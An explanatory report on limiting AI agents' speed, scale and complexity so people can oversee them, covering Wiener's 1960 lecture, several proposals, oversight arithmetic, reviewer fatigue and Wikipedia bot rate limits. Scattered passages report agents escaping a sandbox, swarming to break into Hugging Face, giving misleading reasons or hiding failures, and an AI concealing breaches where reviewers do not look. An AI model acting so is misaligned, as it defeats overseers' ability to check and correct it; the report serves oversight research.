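# Limiting advanced AI to a speed, scale and complexity that people can follow

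## What is proposed, and by whom?

Human-paced limits would keep the speed, scale and complexity of an AI's actions low enough for people to follow what it does. The idea comes from thinking about AI systems far more capable than people. It concerns agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. The limits would apply in the human domain, meaning the places, institutions and activities in which people live, decide or bear the results.

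Human-paced limits are meant to let people check whether an AI more capable than they are is keeping an agreement with them. Suppose a very capable AI has agreed to run a country's electricity grid but to let elected officials decide who goes without power in a shortage. The AI then takes several million actions a day. Some of them move power between regions in ways that might amount to deciding who goes without, and an engineer would need a week to find out whether any particular one did. Nobody can read the full log, so the officials couldn't tell whether the AI was keeping its word, at least until somewhere lost power. Under the limits, the AI would take fewer and simpler actions, and the officials could see for themselves whether it was keeping the agreement.

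Much less capable agents already strain the people who oversee them. People cannot approve every step when agents carry out long, complex sequences of actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents are hard to oversee because they can work at superhuman speed and scale, interact with other agents and their own subagents, and reason in ways people understand poorly. Emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not help much either, because some actions cannot be undone.

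No single author has put forward the whole proposal. Its parts appear in a 1959 lecture, some fiction, a few essays and the recent literature on overseeing agents.

### Three limits

Speed is the number of actions each agent takes per hour. An AI that runs a town's buses could change the timetable every few minutes as passengers move about. With a limit on speed, it would do so once a month, and riders would have time to read the new timetable and complain.

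Scale is the number of agents that act at once. A landlord with 5,000 flats could use 5,000 agents to negotiate rents on the same afternoon, each with access to the rents the others had just agreed. A limit on scale would allow only a handful of agents, few enough for a tenants' association to compare their offers.

Complexity is the time a person needs to understand one action. An AI that manages a family's savings might find an arrangement of forty linked accounts and loans that earns slightly more than anything simpler. A limit on complexity would make it choose a plan the family could understand in an evening.

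Limiting only one of speed, scale and complexity does little. Speed multiplied by scale gives the number of actions the AI takes per hour, and multiplying that by complexity gives the hours people must spend studying each hour of the AI's work. If an agent slows to a tenth of its former pace but nine more agents join it at that pace, people have as much to study as before.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe for civilization, says nearly the same three things undermine direct review: speed, complexity and the volume of decisions. It argues that reviewers need usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to step in and some means of changing the outcome, and that without these, approval is mostly a formality. It proposes using automated checks and narrow permissions to keep consequential actions within bounds that people can assess,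 and leaving other actions alone, so that people don't have to review everything. Human-paced limits go further, because inside the human domain people should be able to follow the AI's conduct itself, not only the parts a filter selects.

### Wiener's argument

The reasoning is at least as old as the first game-playing programs that learned. It appears in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. The paper argues against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by studying the record of past games. After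 ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen.

The argument continues that machines act far faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks, so they can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. People may in principle be able to understand whatever a machine does eventually, but nothing guarantees that they will understand it in much less time than the machine takes to do it. They might need years or generations, by which time the machine may have long since finished. Criticism depends on understanding, so it may also come too late to matter, just as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. If people are to head off a disaster, their understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance.

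Wiener distinguishes the power to stop a machine from the knowledge of when to stop it. The operators of a very fast machine can switch it off, but they do not know until too late that they should. They are like people with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense their bodies' position. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before the sorcerer comes home. Wiener adds that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. In another example, a bottle factory runs for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

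The factory is the most useful of these cases because it shows that a difference in speed is enough to defeat control, even when there is almost no complexity. Anyone can understand a machine that makes bottles. The owner gets into trouble only because the bottles pile up faster than news about the market arrives.

Wiener advised that if people use a machine so fast and irrevocable that they cannot interfere once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He did not propose slowing the machine down. People could respond to his warning by getting the purpose right in advance, which is roughly what most research on AI alignment has tried to do, or by having the machine act slowly enough for them to interfere. Human-paced limits take the second approach. A later passage of the lecture gives them some support, because Wiener traces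 much of the danger to a mismatch between the time scales of people and machines, which could be reduced by slowing the machine as well as by speeding up people.

### Where the limits would sit

Some later authors would build the limits into the AI or the machinery it runs on, while others would impose them on the people who set agents to work.

Lester Leong's *Slowed ASI* (the letters stand for artificial superintelligence) would build it into the hardware. Leong starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguished minds that think better than people, minds that think faster, and groups of minds that achieve more by working together. Leong treats the three as factors in a product:

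total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

Leong suggests running advanced AI on inherently slow materials, such as DNA, enzymes or oscillating chemical reactions. Slowing the clock on ordinary chips is not enough for Leong, who wants a speed limit that nobody could raise. If the quality of AI minds rises while their speed or number falls by at least as much, the combined total need not grow, and people can examine a very good mind at their own pace. Leong imagines a plant that takes thirty or forty years to produce a theory as good as relativity, which took Einstein about ten, leaving people plenty of time to examine it. Training would probably have to start on fast machines and move to slow ones afterwards.

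One reader replied that it would be easier to slow down ordinary computers. This reader guessed that unusual hardware would help by making it hard for the AI to spread to other machines or speed itself up, though the AI might still write a version of itself for a normal computer. The reader also thought any scheme that requires the field to start over was unlikely to succeed while progress is so fast. A defender of the idea agreed that it could work on standard computers, but doubted that even old ones would be slow enough, since calculators from the 1960s already multiply faster than any human. The defender also described an experiment to test whether a weaker model running fast can supervise a stronger model running slowly, on a task where it would fail if both ran at the same speed.

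Leong's product is illustrative and not based on measurements. It describes the AI's power, whereas the electricity grid officials are worried about their own workload. Leong would slow the AI's thinking, while human-paced limits apply to its actions. An AI that thinks slowly can still produce a plan that nobody understands, and one that thinks very fast could do only a few simple things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, put a list of design principles for a limited AI into a work of fiction. In the story, an invented civilization prepares for the day when it may have to build such an AI in a hurry. Several of the principles would keep the AI's work within human reach. Every task and subtask has limits on space, time, knowledge and effort, so the AI might look for a solution for five minutes, but never simply until it finds one. It prefers ordinary solutions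 to ingenious ones. Its concepts have short descriptions in its operators' language, so they can look inside and read what it is doing. The story treats it as dangerous to have the AI explain a plan that no human could grasp, because the AI would be choosing words for their power to make the operators feel that they had understood. People carry out vital steps themselves where they can, unless this would make the AI too slow to be useful.

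That proviso matters because the builders in the story need the AI for something urgent and give up speed only where the task allows. The principles are also meant for people who control the design from the start, and are much less useful to people facing an AI that already exists and has made them a promise.

Max Harms describes similar conduct in short stories about a servant named Cora and her master, Prince. Cora is corrigible, which means roughly that she regards herself as a possibly flawed tool and tries to keep Prince able to correct her. When told to do the laundry, she sees that she could hire a cheap laundry service and use the time saved to earn the fee. But Prince is not there to discuss it, and elaborate plans are more likely to have effects he did not foresee, so she washes the clothes in the usual way. Harms calls this straightforwardness. To illustrate local scope, he has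 Cora reflect that people all over the world are dying of preventable causes. She raises the matter with Prince but does not set out to save them, because that would take her far beyond anything he could easily correct. When Prince wants a factory built faster, she is reluctant to make copies of herself and checks repeatedly that he understands the risk.

The story about cognitive legibility is the closest to this report's subject. (Conduct is legible when an observer can work out its purpose and likely effects from watching it or reading its record.) Cora keeps a journal of her thoughts for Prince to read. She notices that her ideas about medicine are becoming too complicated for him and warns him that he may soon be unable to correct them. To narrow the gap, she proposes to teach him some biology, write a book about her views, and forget some of her more unusual beliefs, but she waits for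 his consent before changing anything. Harms shows a drawback in another story, where Cora follows Prince while he is trying to rest because she wants his attention in case she needs correcting. Harms also says that the stories show what people should want from an AI and leave open how to produce it.

Other authors would leave the AI as it is and restrict its use. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants the law to forbid large swarms of agents. Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, is not against them but thinks they need a human in the loop. He argues that this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", because no person or team could keep track of what a larger group was doing. The essay, published in September 2026, draws on recent events. OpenAI had set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the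 equations of fluid flow, and they solved it. In a test, also at OpenAI, some 1,200 agents found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Researchers at Google DeepMind, whom Davenport cites, hope that agents will monitor one another, but he would rely on people to do it.

Davenport offers the figure of ten as a guess. The Hugging Face case also shows that such a law would be harder to write than the essay acknowledges. OpenAI meant the 1,200 agents in that case to work separately, but they became a swarm when they found a way to communicate. A legal limit on scale would have to count the agents that could communicate with each other, whatever their operator intended.

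Davenport's limit concerns scale. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, is mainly concerned with speed and complexity in programming, the one trade where agents had by then become routine. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that Mario Zechner has some authority here because he created the Pi framework, on which the agent OpenClaw relies. Zechner argues that the slowness of human programmers used to limit how fast mistakes built up, though nobody noticed. A person can add only so many mistakes to a program in a day, and at some point the mess becomes painful enough that someone cleans it up. Agents can turn out 20,000 lines in a few hours, without the pain that prompts people to clean up. Each agent sees only part of the program, so agents duplicate code and pile one abstraction on another. Within weeks, two people with a set of agents can make a program as tangled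 as those that large companies used to take years to produce. By then neither the people nor the agents can find everything that needs repair.

Zechner therefore tells programmers to cap the code their agents write each day at the amount they can actually review, and to write by hand whatever gives the system its shape, such as its architecture. The cap limits speed, and writing the architecture by hand limits complexity, since programmers understand a structure better when they have built it step by step. Zechner admits that the evidence is anecdotal and labels the advice as good "for now". Some of the complaints, for instance that agents do not learn from their errors, are about the models of March 2026 and may not apply to later ones. The point about the bottleneck is more likely to last, because a programmer who has not read the code does not know what is in it, however good the code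 is.

Researchers have begun to generalise this advice. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) draws on a review of writing about slow software development. It proposes judging any deliberate delay by how long it holds up the work, how much human attention it takes, and what chances for oversight it creates. A pause is worth little if the developers lack the information to use it or cannot act on what they learn, and a late intervention can cost more than an earlier one would have. So far this is a research programme, and its experiments have not yet been run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* offers a looser arrangement, in which agents stop for human decisions at points chosen according to how risky and how reversible the next action is, and need fewer approvals as they prove reliable. That would add pauses to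 an agent's work without limiting its pace between them.

### Slowing conduct and slowing development

Much of the public argument about slowing AI in 2026 has been about "pacing the frontier", the common phrase for controlling when AI systems above a certain level of ability come into existence, rather than about keeping AI to a speed, scale and complexity that people can follow. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines the phrase this way, and suggests measures that all apply to companies that build AI. One would require them to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70 percent, to serving customers, and perhaps another 25 percent to safety research that they publish. Another would let them use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A third would require them to keep risk below a set limit, for example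 a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The pauses of 2026 were of this kind, and did not make any working agent slower, smaller or simpler. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

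Slowing development can even speed up conduct. The strictest version of the AI Futures Project's scheme would require companies to devote all their computing power to customers. Training would stop, and the machines that had been doing it would run existing models instead, so there could be more agents at work than before. Conversely, a government could make every agent in its hospitals and courts work slowly while laboratories went on building stronger systems as fast as they could.

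Limits on how AI agents operate and limits on the pace of AI development overlap in AI laboratories. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in the process. When agents do the research, a cap on how many experiments they run per day would slow both their work and AI development. Davenport connects the two kinds of limit differently, offering a ban on swarms as the specific measure that calls for a general slowdown have lacked. Wiener considered both in 1960. The lecture ends by discussing the development of science and warning against the naive assumption that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better.

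A pause in development gives people time to prepare, and they might use it to work out what limits to set on AI's conduct. But AI built after the pause may still act a thousand times faster than anyone can follow.

### From manageable work to a believable promise

Most of these authors wanted a safe design or a manageable job. Leong, Yudkowsky and Harms asked what sort of AI people should build. Zechner wanted software that its makers could still repair, and Davenport wanted agents to stop breaking into things. In each case, people choose the limit and try to enforce it through hardware, training, law or self-discipline. None of these authors quite goes on to propose using the same limits to let people believe that a powerful AI is keeping its word.

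The step makes the AI a party to an agreement, able to exceed the limits but keeping to them because it said it would. The limits must then help people catch deliberate breaches as well as accidents. A programmer who reads nine-tenths of an agent's code will catch something like nine-tenths of its accidental errors, which may be enough. But an AI that meant to break its terms would hide the breach in the tenth that nobody reads. So the officials with their grid would need a pace at which they could follow everything that bears on the terms, while Zechner needs only a pace that keeps the program in decent order.

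Officials would also be able to check whether the AI was keeping to its limits on speed and scale without understanding its actions, which a programmer has little need to do. It takes real understanding to tell whether the AI has usurped a decision about who loses power, but a clerk could count its actions per hour and the number of agents at work. If the AI had promised to stay under fifty actions an hour and the clerk counted sixty, the officials would know it had broken its promise before they understood any of those actions. Complexity is harder to measure, because someone has to try to understand an action to find out how long it takes to understand. The count of agents is also limited to those the clerk can see.

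## How slow, small and simple must an AI be for people to follow it?

People can keep up with a group of agents only if they can review actions as fast as the agents take them. This gives a simple condition:

agents × actions per agent per hour × share of actions reviewed × hours per review ≤ reviewers at work

Human-paced limits would hold down the number of agents (scale), the actions each agent takes per hour (speed) and the hours each review takes (complexity). People choose what share of actions to review, and could lower it by checking only a sample. Each reviewer can do one hour of review per hour, so the left side of the condition is the number of reviewers needed.

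Suppose ten agents each take 60 actions an hour, and people review every action. If a review takes one minute, ten reviewers can keep up. If it takes ten minutes, keeping up requires 100 reviewers, slower agents or fewer agents.

| Agents | Actions per agent per hour | Minutes per review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
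| 1,000 | 60 | 10 | 10,000 |

If an AI running a country's electricity grid took three million actions a day, people would have to review 125,000 an hour. At one minute each, reviewing them would occupy about 2,080 people day and night. A person works perhaps 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so officials would have to employ nearly 9,000 reviewers. One minute is also a low estimate, because an engineer might need a week to understand some of the actions.

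The officials could instead start from the staff they have. If 20 reviewers each spent 15 minutes on an action, their review capacity would be 80 actions an hour. The AI would have to run the grid with that many actions instead of the 125,000 an hour it had been taking.

By this arithmetic, 80 agents that each take one action an hour are as easy to follow as one agent that takes 80. In practice, the 80 agents would probably be harder to follow, because agents that work on the same grid affect each other. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 100 agents can form 4,950. If a reviewer has to consider even a few of these pairs to understand one action, adding agents makes each review longer and increases the number of reviews.

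Limits on speed can also make actions more complex. An agent allowed one action an hour could issue a single instruction that changes the output of forty power stations. It would stay within its limit while its reviewer fell further behind. Whoever sets the limits therefore has to specify how much one action can include.

The condition is a bare minimum, because actions come in bursts and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, one reviewer handles actions that arrive at random. If the reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average action waits ρ/(1 − ρ) times as long as a review takes. When a reviewer needs ten minutes per action and is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is an hour and a half. At 99 percent, it is more than sixteen hours. Agents that need approval would sit idle during the wait, while those that don't would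 have acted long before anyone reviewed what they did. So people who want to follow an AI as it works need plenty of spare reviewing time.

### Reading speed and the time it takes to stop

Following a single action by an AI agent can require a lot of reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what a person overseeing an agent may have to take in: its written reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and the inputs it gives them, its exchanges with other components, and the work it produces.

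A token is a word or a piece of one, and four tokens make about three words, so an agent that writes 100 tokens a second writes about 4,500 words a minute. An adult ordinarily reads plain prose at about 238 words a minute, so it would take about 19 people, reading without a break, to keep up with this one agent. Few people can check a contract or a computer program as fast as they read a magazine, so checking such work would take more people.

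Reviewers could save time by reading only an agent's actions, which may be easy to understand, but the purpose of an action is often visible only in the reasoning. An agent might write 5,000 words of reasoning before a single action, and even that reasoning can mislead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that hid their failures.

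People would also have to read the messages that agents send each other. Davenport describes 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them all.

Speed also determines how much an agent can do after someone has decided to stop it. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the company's system for tracking and stopping models across its research computers, model output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. In that time, an agent that writes 100 tokens a second can produce about 2,600 words, which take eleven minutes to read. One that runs one command a second can run 35 more commands, and 1,200 such agents can run 42,000. An agent that takes one action a minute would take at most one more.

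The 35 seconds begin only once somebody has decided to step in. As Wiener pointed out, people also need to know when to stop a machine. Finding that out usually takes longer than stopping it. If an engineer needs ten minutes to see that something is wrong, an agent that runs one command a second will have run more than 600 by the time it stops. At one command a minute, it will have run ten or eleven. Stopping the agent does not reverse any of them, so the engineer has to work out which ones need undoing, and eleven commands are much easier to go through than 600.

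### Do reviewers understand what they approve?

If the condition is met, somebody has time to look at every action. Whether they understand what they see depends on their attention and skill, and there are signs that overseeing machines reduces both.

Drawing on decades of research into automation, Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". One way this happens is through approval fatigue, in which users who have repeatedly granted an agent permission stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell and colleagues explain this with psychologists' distinction between quick, automatic judgement and slow, deliberate thought. Reviewing an agent calls for deliberate thought, but routine decisions encourage quick judgement, and people do not easily switch between the two mid-task. Research cited in the paper found that experienced programmers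 took such shortcuts, assuming that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The loss of skill is slower. Mitchell and colleagues call it the "irony of automation", a phrase from a 1983 paper by Bainbridge. As a machine does more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is going on, so they are least ready to step in when they are most needed. An engineer who used to balance the grid by hand can probably tell when an AI is doing it strangely. After ten years of only approving the AI's decisions, the same engineer may not be able to, and a new recruit may never learn to.

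Slower agents should reduce the fatigue that reviewers get from a high volume of requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. Sending every action for review let more danger through than sending 64 to 72 percent of them. However, Turan assumed the rate of fatigue and did not measure it in people.

Slowing an agent does not restore people's skills, because they still are not doing the work themselves. It may even make it harder for them to pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues report that people lose the ability to engage with a system that rarely needs them. A reviewer who sees six actions an hour, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, will see 12,000 actions. If only one of them is bad, the reviewer will spend almost the whole year approving acceptable actions and could easily approve the bad one too.

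It is uncertain how much of this applies to slow agents. Mitchell and colleagues give few numbers and do not compare people who oversee slow agents with people who oversee fast ones. Some of their evidence is programmers' own accounts of being bored, and some comes from people using chatbots to write essays, which is quite different from supervising a power grid. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while a plan is under way, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt in time. The second part of that reply would be much weaker if agents were slowed down, because people would have more time to learn what a particular AI tends to do, provided that it did not keep changing.

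The paper also describes ways to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. An employer can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch, or look for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Other measures, such as enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, having them write down their own view before they see the agent's, and regular practice at doing the job without AI, are meant to keep reviewers capable. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge people's performance.

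Planted errors would be particularly useful for setting human-paced limits because they measure reviewers' comprehension, which officials would otherwise have to guess. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, they are in effect reviewing about 60 percent of the actions, even if they have opened every file. The officials could slow the AI until the reviewers caught nearly all of them. If the score stopped improving at 45 out of 50, they would know that more time no longer helped and that the remaining misses were due to the complexity of the work or the reviewers' lack of skill.

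The officials would learn less about deliberate breaches from planted errors. A colleague who plants an error is guessing what a mistake would look like, while a very capable AI with something to hide could learn what reviewers tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that present agents might choose plans, explanations or timing to keep people from noticing bad behaviour. Training could push agents this way unintentionally. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward agents for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would think such an agent had become easier to follow.

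The reviewers in the condition should therefore be attentive and competent, not merely on duty. If they can concentrate for only half a shift, the officials need twice as many of them, or an AI that runs at half the speed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than people can review, and warns that it can go on silently well before any particular failure. The officials could therefore fail to meet the condition for months without noticing.

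### What one company did when its output doubled

Software companies have already had to deal with agents that produce more than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that somebody normally checks before they become part of it.

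The firm roughly met its target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Because the workforce also grew, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If review time increases with the number of lines, each reviewer's workload may have more than tripled.

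Under the review condition, a firm in this position can find more reviewers, review a smaller share of the work, spend less time on each review, or slow the agents down. This firm did the first three. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Human reviews also seem to have become less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

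That figure of three reviews a month is the study's closest measure of review capacity, and it hardly changed when the work doubled. It is imperfect because a reviewer may read a change carefully, understand it and have nothing to add. Some evidence also suggests that reviewers took AI's work seriously. Comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, He and colleagues found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge.

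Other firms may be under similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 percent of respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7 percent said the increase was moderate or significant.

Software quality did not visibly suffer at the firm that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly. In the week or two after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is evidence against the fear that software quickly gets worse when people read less of the code. Perhaps the automated reviewers worked well, or human reviews had never caught much.

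A low number of reversals is not evidence that anybody understood the software. People reverse a change when they notice that it has done harm, so a program that works will have very few reversals even if nobody understands it. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out problems that their measures miss, such as defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They add that the firm may have put its AI label mostly on safer changes.

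Working code may be enough for a firm that sells software, but the grid officials can't judge an AI by results alone. An AI that had quietly taken over the decision about who goes without power might still reduce blackouts, and an official who looked only at results would conclude that it was keeping its word.

### Complexity that more time does not cure

In *Governing AI Agents*, which applies the economics and law of delegation to AI, Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Limiting speed and scale would not make those decisions interpretable. Twelve reviewers who each need a year to understand an action can follow an AI that takes twelve actions a year, but they cannot follow an AI at any speed if no amount of study would let them understand its actions.

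Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI could do things that nobody had dreamed of. He means an AI that is to people roughly as people are to ants, and human concepts would be "an awkward fit at best". No person can give a direct example, because anything a person could describe is something people can think of. Conitzer therefore imagines the memoirs of humans who have somehow come to serve ants, in the way that the ants themselves would want.

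In one memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside colonies to have more to kill. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans kill them. If the ants understood the arrangement, they would prefer to have no humans around, but they have no concept of a farm and nobody can explain it to them, even afterwards. In another memoir, the humans can only pass on information. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives.

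Slowing the humans down would not have helped in either case. The ants would not have understood an anteater farm any better if the humans had built only one in a century.

Unlike ants, people have language and culture, can write things down and teach their children, and could use AI to help them learn, and these differences may matter here. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligent AI would understand each subject only as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as several generations could by working together. With a lot of effort, people could then still contribute usefully to decisions. Limiting AI to a human pace would work well in that case, since the AI could wait while people studied. But Conitzer doubts that people could ever understand everything important, and gives quantum physics as a possible sign of the limit, because a century after its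 development people have made little progress towards understanding it intuitively.

Quantum physics seems a weaker example here than it was for Conitzer's purposes. Physicists may lack an intuition for it, but they can predict what a laser or a transistor will do, and the grid officials mostly need predictions like that. They want to know an action's purpose and likely effects, which they can sometimes learn without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, because they could see what it did for patients. People could treat some of an AI's stranger proposals the same way, by running a small trial and waiting a long time to see what happens. But just as the ants would not have known to look for an anteater farm, people would find only the effects that somebody thought to look for.

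People can also be unable to check an argument even when they understand every concept in it. AI safety researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the AI claims that its new plan for the grid will keep every hospital supplied under any of ten million combinations of faults. It supports this with 1,000 smaller claims, each covering 10,000 combinations. If one of the smaller claims is false, so is the overall claim. But an engineer who picks one and studies it for a day will almost certainly find that it holds, because 999 of the 1,000 do.

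The AI may be honest but unable to identify which of its claims is false, so the engineers could question it for weeks without finding out. A second AI assigned to look for the flaw might also fail to find it, and could report only that it suspected there was one.

More time helps in this example, because 1,000 engineers could check all the claims in a day. It helps less with longer arguments, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an engineer judges each step correctly 99 percent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting every step right is about 90 percent for ten steps and about 37 percent for 100. A slower AI gives the engineer longer to think about each step but doesn't reduce the number of steps, which is a reason to limit complexity directly instead of relying on low speed to make up for it.

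An AI could respond to both problems by choosing only options that people can grasp and that need only short arguments. One of Conitzer's memoirs describes something like this. The humans may study whatever they like but may take only actions that the ants would recognise. When they find an infected ant, they lead it away from the colony and keep other ants from following. They could develop an antifungal but don't, because it is far beyond what the ants could understand, and many colonies eventually collapse.

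The rule in that memoir is weaker than it looks, because the ants recognise that a human is moving one of them but do not know why. Conitzer points out that the humans might lead ants towards an anteater in order to enjoy killing the anteater at the last moment. To prevent that, the ants would need to understand the reason for an action as well as the action itself. Another memoir suggests a stricter rule, under which the humans may develop theories that the ants cannot understand but may not act on them, and the ants in that memoir also die of the fungus.

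People could test whether an AI was choosing only actions they could understand. Before each important action, a few people would write down what they thought the action was for and what it would cause, without seeing the AI's forecast. If they were often wrong, the actions would be too complex, even if the AI's explanations had seemed clear. The test would also offer some protection against the danger in Yudkowsky's story, where an AI chooses words that make people feel they have understood. It would work badly for actions whose effects take decades to appear.

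Even if every option is simple, the AI's reasons for choosing among them may not be. An AI that runs a town's buses might find 1,000 timetables, each of which any passenger could read in five minutes, and pick one that slowly draws shoppers away from one district. Passengers would understand every line of it without learning why the AI chose it. They could ask to see the other 999, but reading them all would take each passenger 83 hours. It would be easier to give the AI a rule for choosing, such as the shortest average wait. Anyone who found a timetable with a shorter average wait could then show that the AI had broken the rule.

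## Where have machines already been slowed for people's sake?

Wikipedia, factories and stock exchanges have slowed machines to benefit the people around them. Wikipedia's rule comes closest to limiting AI to what people can follow, because it is partly meant to let people check what the machines have done.

### Wikipedia's bots

Some Wikipedia volunteers run bots, programs that make routine edits such as renaming a category on thousands of pages. Wikipedia's bot policy holds bots to high standards because they can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can do severe damage. Operators should run approved bots "at a rate that permits review of their edits when necessary", except on the most urgent tasks, and bots on trial should also keep to such a rate. A bot that removes vandalism may therefore edit faster than one that renames categories. By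 custom, no bot makes more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval.

Under the policy, bots without a flag on their account should also edit more slowly, because their edits show up in the watchlists that people use to follow particular pages, and a fast bot would bury everyone else's edits. Approved bots normally get the flag. They can then edit faster, but people see less of what they do because Wikipedia's software leaves their edits out of the standard list of recent changes.

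On Wikipedia, people examine a bot before it gets its flag. The operator describes the task and the intended editing rate to a group of experienced users, who usually allow a short trial and monitor it. The operator must review the trial edits and repair any damage. Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval. The policy also limits complexity by generally barring unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context. This includes correcting spelling, because nobody can foresee every case in which a misspelling is deliberate. Wikipedia's editors were stricter with language models. In March 2026 they prohibited people from using them to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for copy-editing one's own text.

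A bot making twenty edits a minute would occupy ten people if each edit took 30 seconds to check. The bot rules of an online music database, *Code of Conduct / Bots*, set a much lower limit of 1,000 edits a day per bot, so that users who want to check every edit can do so. At 30 seconds each, checking 1,000 edits would take one person a little over eight hours.

Wikipedia's editors have disagreed for years about whether the delay between a bot's edits is for the reviewers or for the servers. In an August 2008 discussion, *Bot policy/Archive 23*, one editor complained of checking a watchlist in the morning and finding that a faulty bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. The editor wanted new bots to make only five edits a minute at first, so that people had a decent chance to step in. Another editor replied that trials usually end after 50 or 100 edits, so their speed hardly matters.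 This editor argued that after the trial, the main reason for a limit was to reduce the load on the servers, because people could quickly undo a faulty bot's edits with automated tools.

In *RFC*, a request for comment on the global policy for Wikipedia and its sister sites, Vituzzu (2016) wanted to update or remove a limit of five edits a minute because it dated from 2007 and the servers had become much faster since. Another contributor answered that the delay also gave people a chance to catch disastrous malfunctions, and closed the request. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the developers' tracking site, proposed capping each account at 80 edits and 40 new pages a minute on Wikidata, the database that supplies facts to the various Wikipedias. Seven of the eight reasons listed are technical, and the last is that editors can't keep up with the changes well enough to review them.

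The purpose of a speed limit matters because reviewers and servers need different limits. Many bots slow down when the servers are busy and speed up when demand is low, which is probably when the fewest people are awake to watch. A complaint on Wikimedia Phabricator described Wikidata bots that obeyed the servers' busy signal. They could edit only about half the time, and they ran at full speed whenever they were allowed to edit. That may suit a server, but reviewers would get the edits in bursts.

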